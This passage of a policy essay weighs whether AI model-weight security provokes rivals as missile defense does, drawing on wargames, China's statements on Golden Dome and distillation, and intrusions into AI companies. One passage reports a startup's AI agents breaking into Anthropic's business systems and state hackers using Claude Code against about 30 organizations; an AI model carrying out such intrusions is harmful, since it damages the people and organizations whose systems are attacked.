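In 2015, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston surveyed people in China about how they would judge a leader who made concessions in a territorial crisis. Approval rose above the baseline when the leader appealed to China's peaceful identity, cited the cost to its development, accepted UN mediation or promised economic sanctions instead of force. It fell below the baseline when the leader gave way to American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks. Mutual sabotage relies on threats to make governments hold back, but if Chinese leaders care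 about public opinion, an open American threat might make it harder for them to do so.

### What players do in AI race games

Tabletop exercises let people react to each other over several hours, instead of answering one question. The best-documented AI exercise is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies as they work toward AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or steam power did. They can act openly or in secret, and a facilitator uses dice to help decide what happens.

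Stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the players' most common actions. Teams that had neglected security often found out near the end that a rival had stolen what they had spent the whole game building. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their defenses, but thefts still succeeded when the thieves rolled well.

According to the insurance argument, theft should calm the team that is behind. In these games, however, a late theft often made things less stable. It sometimes led to further attacks, sometimes to negotiations, and sometimes to no reaction. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider poor security one of the most likely triggers for a conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race.

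Theft also meant that more teams finished with a dangerous system. The game checks each system's safety separately, and a single unsafe one can ruin the outcome for everybody. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that two were both safe would be only 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

In quite a few games, though, the team in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. One typical operation was a joint cyberattack by China and Tencent that would either halt Alphabet's project or put them in a position to steal the technology. The facilitators came to think that the runner-up would feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already guaranteed its independence.

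The games provide less evidence about hardening itself, because each team has a single "cyber power" score that it uses both to break into other teams' systems and to defend its own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that building up cyber power could be more destabilizing than building up military power, possibly because teams can do it in secret. This isn't evidence against weight security, since a company doesn't get better at hacking by securing its weights. But it does suggest that published security measures would cause less alarm than secret ones.

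Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on the conditions for deterrence, describes a calmer pattern from two exercises. One is called Superintelligence Rising in the essay and is presumably the same game, and the other is based on *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of a race to superintelligence. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both continued more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development, but cautions that this is "obviously a limited sample".

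The two accounts may describe different stages of a race. Teams can tolerate covert sabotage while everyone still has time to recover, but become desperate when a rival is one turn from winning. Both accounts suggest that sabotage doesn't reliably stop a project. In Intelligence Rising, even cutting off the chip supply only slowed AI progress.

None of this shows how often players steal, harden or attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied on the memories of three facilitators, supplemented by written reports on 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators had also helped design the game, and they decided many of its outcomes. They deliberately made AI progress fast and included a technology powerful enough to be worth fighting over, though skeptics of a decisive strategic advantage doubt that AI would produce such a technology. Many of the players worked in AI or were training to, and none of the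 in-person games took place in China, so the attacks by "China" show what mostly Western players thought China would do.

### An experiment that would test the comparison

A direct test would put people in the position of advisers to state A and tell them that state B leads in AI. Everyone would read the same account of both countries' weapons, chips and models. The experimenter would then assign each person at random to one of four versions:

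| What B has just done | What A can still do about as well as before |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | Steal the weights, sabotage the project, retaliate with nuclear weapons |
| Made its weights much harder to copy | Sabotage, retaliate |
| Made its AI project much harder to sabotage | Steal, retaliate |
| Built a missile defense | Steal, sabotage |

Each measure should cut A's chance of success by the same amount, say from 60% to 5%. Otherwise participants might react to how well the measure works rather than to what it blocks. They would then choose a response on a scale that runs from doing nothing, through racing and covert sabotage, to a missile strike. Diplomatic protest should be a separate option.

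The advisers should also estimate how likely it is that B wants to dominate A. Karl Mueller, in his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. He also lists hardening among the ways to prevent an attack, since it makes the attack look more likely to fail. A defensive measure might therefore make A more afraid of B but also less hopeful about attacking. If these effects canceled out, an experiment that recorded only the final choice could miss both.

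Two more details should vary at random. Half the advisers would learn that criminals had recently attacked B's companies, which would test whether a commercial reason for security reassures them. Half would learn that A had been relying on theft to keep up, which would test the insurance argument and how much A's expectations matter.

The sample would have to be far larger than in the strike surveys. If 30% of advisers would support sabotage when B does nothing new and 40% would when B secures its weights, the experiment would need about 350 people in each version, or 1,400 in each country, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Testing how the extra details change the reactions would take more people.

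Experimental results from the public may apply to leaders better than critics assume. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two. A smaller study with former officials would still be worth running. With 100 officials in each version, it could reliably detect only differences of about 19 percentage points or more, so it would show whether officials react very differently to a missile shield and to secured model weights, but would miss subtler effects.

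The officials could also play it as a game, with separate scores for protection against theft and against sabotage, to see whether reactions build on each other. A third state should sometimes take part, because in Quek's laboratory games players with a nuclear option mostly stayed peaceful in pairs but used the option much more readily in larger groups.

If the missile defense comparison is sound, the advisers who read about secured weights should be about as willing to attack as those who read about the shield. If they were willing only when A had been relying on theft, the insurance argument would explain the danger better. If the advisers whose saboteurs B had shut out reacted most strongly, a company would have good reason to protect its weights with measures that stop copying and do little else.

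## What governments and AI companies have said and done since 2025

Since 2025, China has publicly criticized both an American missile shield and American AI policy, and it described the dangers of each very differently. It made these statements within about 16 months, but the two policies differ in much more than what they protect, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

### China and Russia on Golden Dome

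Golden Dome is President Donald Trump's plan to shield the whole United States from missiles. According to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*, it would expand ground-based interceptors, sensors and command systems. It would also put interceptors in orbit.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Moscow in May 2025, China and Russia called the plan "deeply destabilizing" in the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They accused some nuclear-armed states of preparing for a first strike and counting on missile defenses "to repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike". This closely matches the warhead example, in which B faces a weakened strike after destroying 90 of A's 100 warheads.

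They also said that such policies reveal a wish for "overwhelming military superiority" and, in the end, "absolute strategic security". They predicted an arms race and said they would counter policies aimed at military superiority. So the statement contains the first three steps of the missile defense argument and a forecast of the fourth.

Liang (2025) reports in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* that Beijing and Moscow now allege that Washington is deliberately acquiring a first-strike capability. This charge is harsher than the Soviet one in 1969, when Semenov said only that a thin defense might grow into something that helped a first strike. One reason may be that earlier administrations said their shields were for China, North Korea or Iran, whereas the joint statement by Beijing and Moscow could quote Golden Dome's own aim of stopping missiles from "peer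 and near-peer adversaries".

Some of the criticism is selective. Air University (2025), the US Air Force's center for military education, notes that the two governments did not mention their own work on space-based systems.

China and Russia repeated the complaint in May 2026, when they called Golden Dome "a clear threat to strategic stability". Wang, in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*, notes that this came only days after a summit between Xi and Trump that was supposed to steady relations. Beijing is evidently willing to object to missile defense even when doing so could strain relations. It is harder to say whether it will do more than complain. China was already expanding its nuclear forces before Trump announced the shield, so it will be hard to tell which new missiles are a response to it.

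### Beijing on chips and copying

In the 2025 joint statement, the two governments also opposed using export controls "to technologically and economically contain other States", in a passage about the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They mentioned AI only to call for more cooperation on its military uses, and they didn't mention the security of AI companies.

China has retaliated against U.S. chip controls, which makes them provocative by the definition used here. In December 2024, the day after the United States widened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American chip and weapons makers need.

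The newer dispute is about distillation, a way of copying a model's abilities without taking its weights. A developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains a cheaper model on them. Developers everywhere distill their own models, but American companies forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

In April 2026 the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba,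 Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said the copying had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly reached the models through several indirect routes, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

China's Foreign Ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and called for cooperation. The Commerce Ministry responded more sharply. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and saw the advisory as evidence that Washington wanted a monopoly over computing power. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress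 Chinese AI companies.

| American measure | China's description | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Dome | A threat to strategic stability and an aid to a first strike | Joint condemnation with Russia, and a promise to counter such policies |
| Chip export controls | Containment and a monopoly over computing power | A ban on exporting certain minerals |
| Accusations of copying | Smears and a double standard | A threat of countermeasures if Washington suppresses Chinese companies |
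| Security for model weights | Not mentioned in these statements | None announced in these statements |

Chinese officials talk about missile defense in terms of surviving a nuclear attack, but about AI in terms of fairness, commerce and the right to develop. This suggests that they don't yet put the two in the same category, though a government accused of copying has reason to talk about fairness either way.

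### How much the silence proves

The September advisory also recommended defensive measures to American companies. Neither ministry's reported reply attacked that part. The Commerce Ministry's threat concerned action against Chinese companies, not better protection of American ones. ("Suppress" is an elastic word, of course, and the ministry could decide that it covers closing thousands of Chinese accounts.)

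Even if China has never complained about weight security, its silence would be weak evidence that weight security is harmless. China denies stealing, so it could not object without saying that it minds losing the chance to steal. It can defend distillation as normal practice, but no government describes breaking into a company's servers that way.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking that there's an even chance that American weight security alarms Beijing. If an alarmed government would say so publicly only 20% of the time, and an unalarmed one never would, then silence lowers the estimate to

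(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

That barely changes the estimate. Missile defense is different because governments complain about it freely. If an alarmed Beijing had a 95% chance of protesting Golden Dome, silence would have cut the same estimate to about 5%.

Beijing may also have nothing to complain about yet. The leading companies' commitments mostly aim to stop criminals and insiders, and if Chinese intelligence can still steal the weights, it has lost nothing. If a company has quietly made its weights much safer, Beijing may not know.

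China's reactions to chip controls and to the campaign against copying are better evidence, because these measures openly aim to keep China behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, estimates that closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The current lead is probably shorter. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes a June 2026 estimate of six to nine months from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. On those figures, these measures would extend the lead by 3 to 18 months.

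Washington could therefore use peaceful means to set China back by as much as six months, which is Delaney's threshold for sabotage under MAIM. Beijing has so far answered with mineral controls, denials and threats, but none of those threats involves attacking an American AI project. This is some reason to think Beijing would also respond without violence to measures that block weight theft, which are less visible.

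This evidence is limited because neither policy has achieved what Anthropic wants, so China hasn't yet felt the full loss. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the American plan would frighten Chinese developers. China reacted more strongly over chips than over copying. That fits the research on expectations, because Chinese companies used to buy the chips legally and had planned around them, but it could also be because chips matter more to China's economy.

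### What distillation leaves a rival

Securing a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The answers come through the ordinary product and are tiny compared with the weights, so a cap on outgoing data wouldn't stop it. Anthropic says Chinese companies have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. To stop this, a company has to identify its customers and notice suspicious patterns in their questions.

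A rival that can't steal weights can therefore still use distillation as partial insurance, as long as the leader keeps selling access to its best models. CyberScoop reports that the American agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy. If they're right, weight security alone denies China less than it seems to.

Distillation is poorer insurance than theft because the copy learns only from the answers its maker collects, and it comes after the original. A company that depended entirely on copying would struggle to overtake the model it copied, but a developer can combine copied abilities with discoveries of its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was therefore too confident when he said in September that because the Chinese distill American models, "they can never get ahead of us".

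If the leading AI company stopped selling its best model and used it only for automated research on an SL5 network, within months a rival could no longer rely on stealing or distilling that model to keep up.

### Who has gotten into AI companies

No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, and two well-publicized cases in October 2026 don't change that.

On October 9, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that people used the room to discuss unreleased research, products and dealings with governments. The device, a thumb-sized circuit board that sells for $13.99, was plugged into the back of a television, and its recordings were encrypted. OpenAI said it had evidence that the engineer planned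 to put more devices around the building. According to Associated Press' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026), the company also said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

The engineer is a Saudi national, but the criminal complaint doesn't state what the recordings were for. Ifeng, a Chinese news site, reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. No public evidence so far shows that this was state espionage.

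Later that month Cathedral, a security startup only months old, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to Chowdhary (2026), *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, the agents got in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirms a limited intrusion but says the agents never reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. It says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accuses Cathedral of overstating what the findings mean for national security. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum.

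In 2024 the Justice Department charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential AI files while secretly working for companies in China. The charges concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centers rather than model weights.

| Case | What the person or group sought or reached | Were weights taken? |
|---|---|---|
| Google engineer, charged in 2024 | Files on AI chips and data center software | The charges concerned other secrets |
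| Distillation, since late 2024 | Models' answers | No, the method doesn't need them |
| OpenAI engineer, October 2026 | Executives' conversations | No sign of it, according to OpenAI |
| Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | Pay data, messages, meeting transcripts | No, according to Anthropic |

The last two answers come mainly from the companies, which have good reason to hope the answers are true. A skilled intelligence agency would also try to steal weights without leaving a trace. So although the public cases involved things other than weights, they can't show that weights are safe.

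Still, these cases support the claim that a company needs security regardless of what foreign governments intend. Cathedral is a small startup, and it needed less than a day. Chowdhary also cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organizations. The hackers wanted Claude's help breaking into other people's networks, which required only access to the model.

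AI companies also have ordinary reasons to improve physical security. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a 20-year-old allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Prosecutors say the man had written about AI causing human extinction. A company that added guards and fences after such an attack would have little need to explain them to Beijing, but a lone arsonist would not be a reason to build a bunker.

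The October cases also matter for MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to watch each other's projects. A government could learn a lot about whether an American company is close to superintelligence from its executives' conversations or its staff's messages about new models. Cathedral apparently reached such messages without getting close to the weights. Rivals might therefore stay better informed under strong weight security than MAIM's supporters fear, at least until companies protect their meeting rooms and office software as well as their models.

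### Companies that talk like governments

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the best-known case for securing model weights partly to keep China behind. He argued that American AI companies were practically handing their secrets to China, and that the United States needed a lead of a year or two, not a month or two, to have time to make superintelligence safe. He expected the companies to need the government's help to protect themselves.

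Anthropic's paper makes a similar case for chip controls and action against distillation. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to be ahead of the Chinese Communist Party in AI by 2028, and calls an "overwhelming AI advantage" "a powerful deterrent to aggression". It also expects a lead in AI to produce a growing lead in other military technologies. The paper doesn't discuss weight theft. But a Chinese analyst who has read it knows that Anthropic's aims go beyond keeping criminals out, and will probably remember that when Anthropic next improves its security.

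Anthropic would answer that a large lead is safer than a close race, which would pressure companies on both sides to skip safety work. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts and says it hopes for peaceful relations. These may be good reasons, but they won't reassure the government that is supposed to stay behind. The paper cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. That gap would make stolen weights less useful as insurance and leave China more exposed overall.

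American officials have used stronger language. Bessent also said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." After the October arrest, OpenAI described protecting its technology as "a matter of national importance", wording that could make it harder for a company to be seen as guarding commercial property.

The US government has also intervened in model releases. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of one of its models at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary arrangement to give the government early access to top models, and disclaimed any licensing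 requirement.

A rival could conclude that the US government decides who may use the best American models, and that securing their weights therefore protects a national asset. Kot raises this worry about private companies that serve a state's aims. But the June episode also supports the opposite reading, because the government wouldn't have needed export law to stop Anthropic if it already controlled the company.

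Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* quotes an export rule from the end of Joe Biden's presidency that required a license to transfer certain model weights abroad, because thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule.

Some official help should cause little alarm in China, such as police help with a hidden recorder, which any company would seek. Advice from the NSA is more likely to cause alarm because the agency also breaks into foreign networks, and China may assume it will want the companies' models for attack. NIST's draft on data center security is probably the least alarming kind of help because anyone can read it.

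Chinese commentators already see the American measures as an attempt to stay ahead. Liu Wei, a Beijing professor whom Chen and Li quote, accuses Washington of treating commercial competition as a national security matter and restricting Chinese companies to preserve its lead. This resembles the third step of the missile defense argument, except that Liu accuses the United States of wanting to win a technological contest rather than leave China defenseless.

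Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Some people in the British government therefore feared that companies were following Washington's protectionism. Like Britain's complaint in 1946, this concern is about losing access rather than how well a company guards its weights.

### Closed labs in China

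China also protects its AI industry. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterward that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. These measures protect know-how more than model weights, which DeepSeek already releases publicly.

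Anthropic observes that Chinese companies, which have often published their models' weights for anyone to download, now seem to be keeping their best models private. This would reverse the roles in the missile defense analogy, with an American company watching Chinese ones protect their weights. Anthropic mentions the change only in passing, in a paragraph about how well Chinese models sell, and doesn't treat it as a threat. It complains more about the models that Chinese companies do publish, because anyone can remove their safeguards.

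Some Americans worry about how little they know about unreleased Chinese models. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that Chinese developers might well have very good models they keep to themselves, and that it would be arrogant to assume otherwise. He was talking about how capable those models might be, not about Americans losing a chance to copy them.
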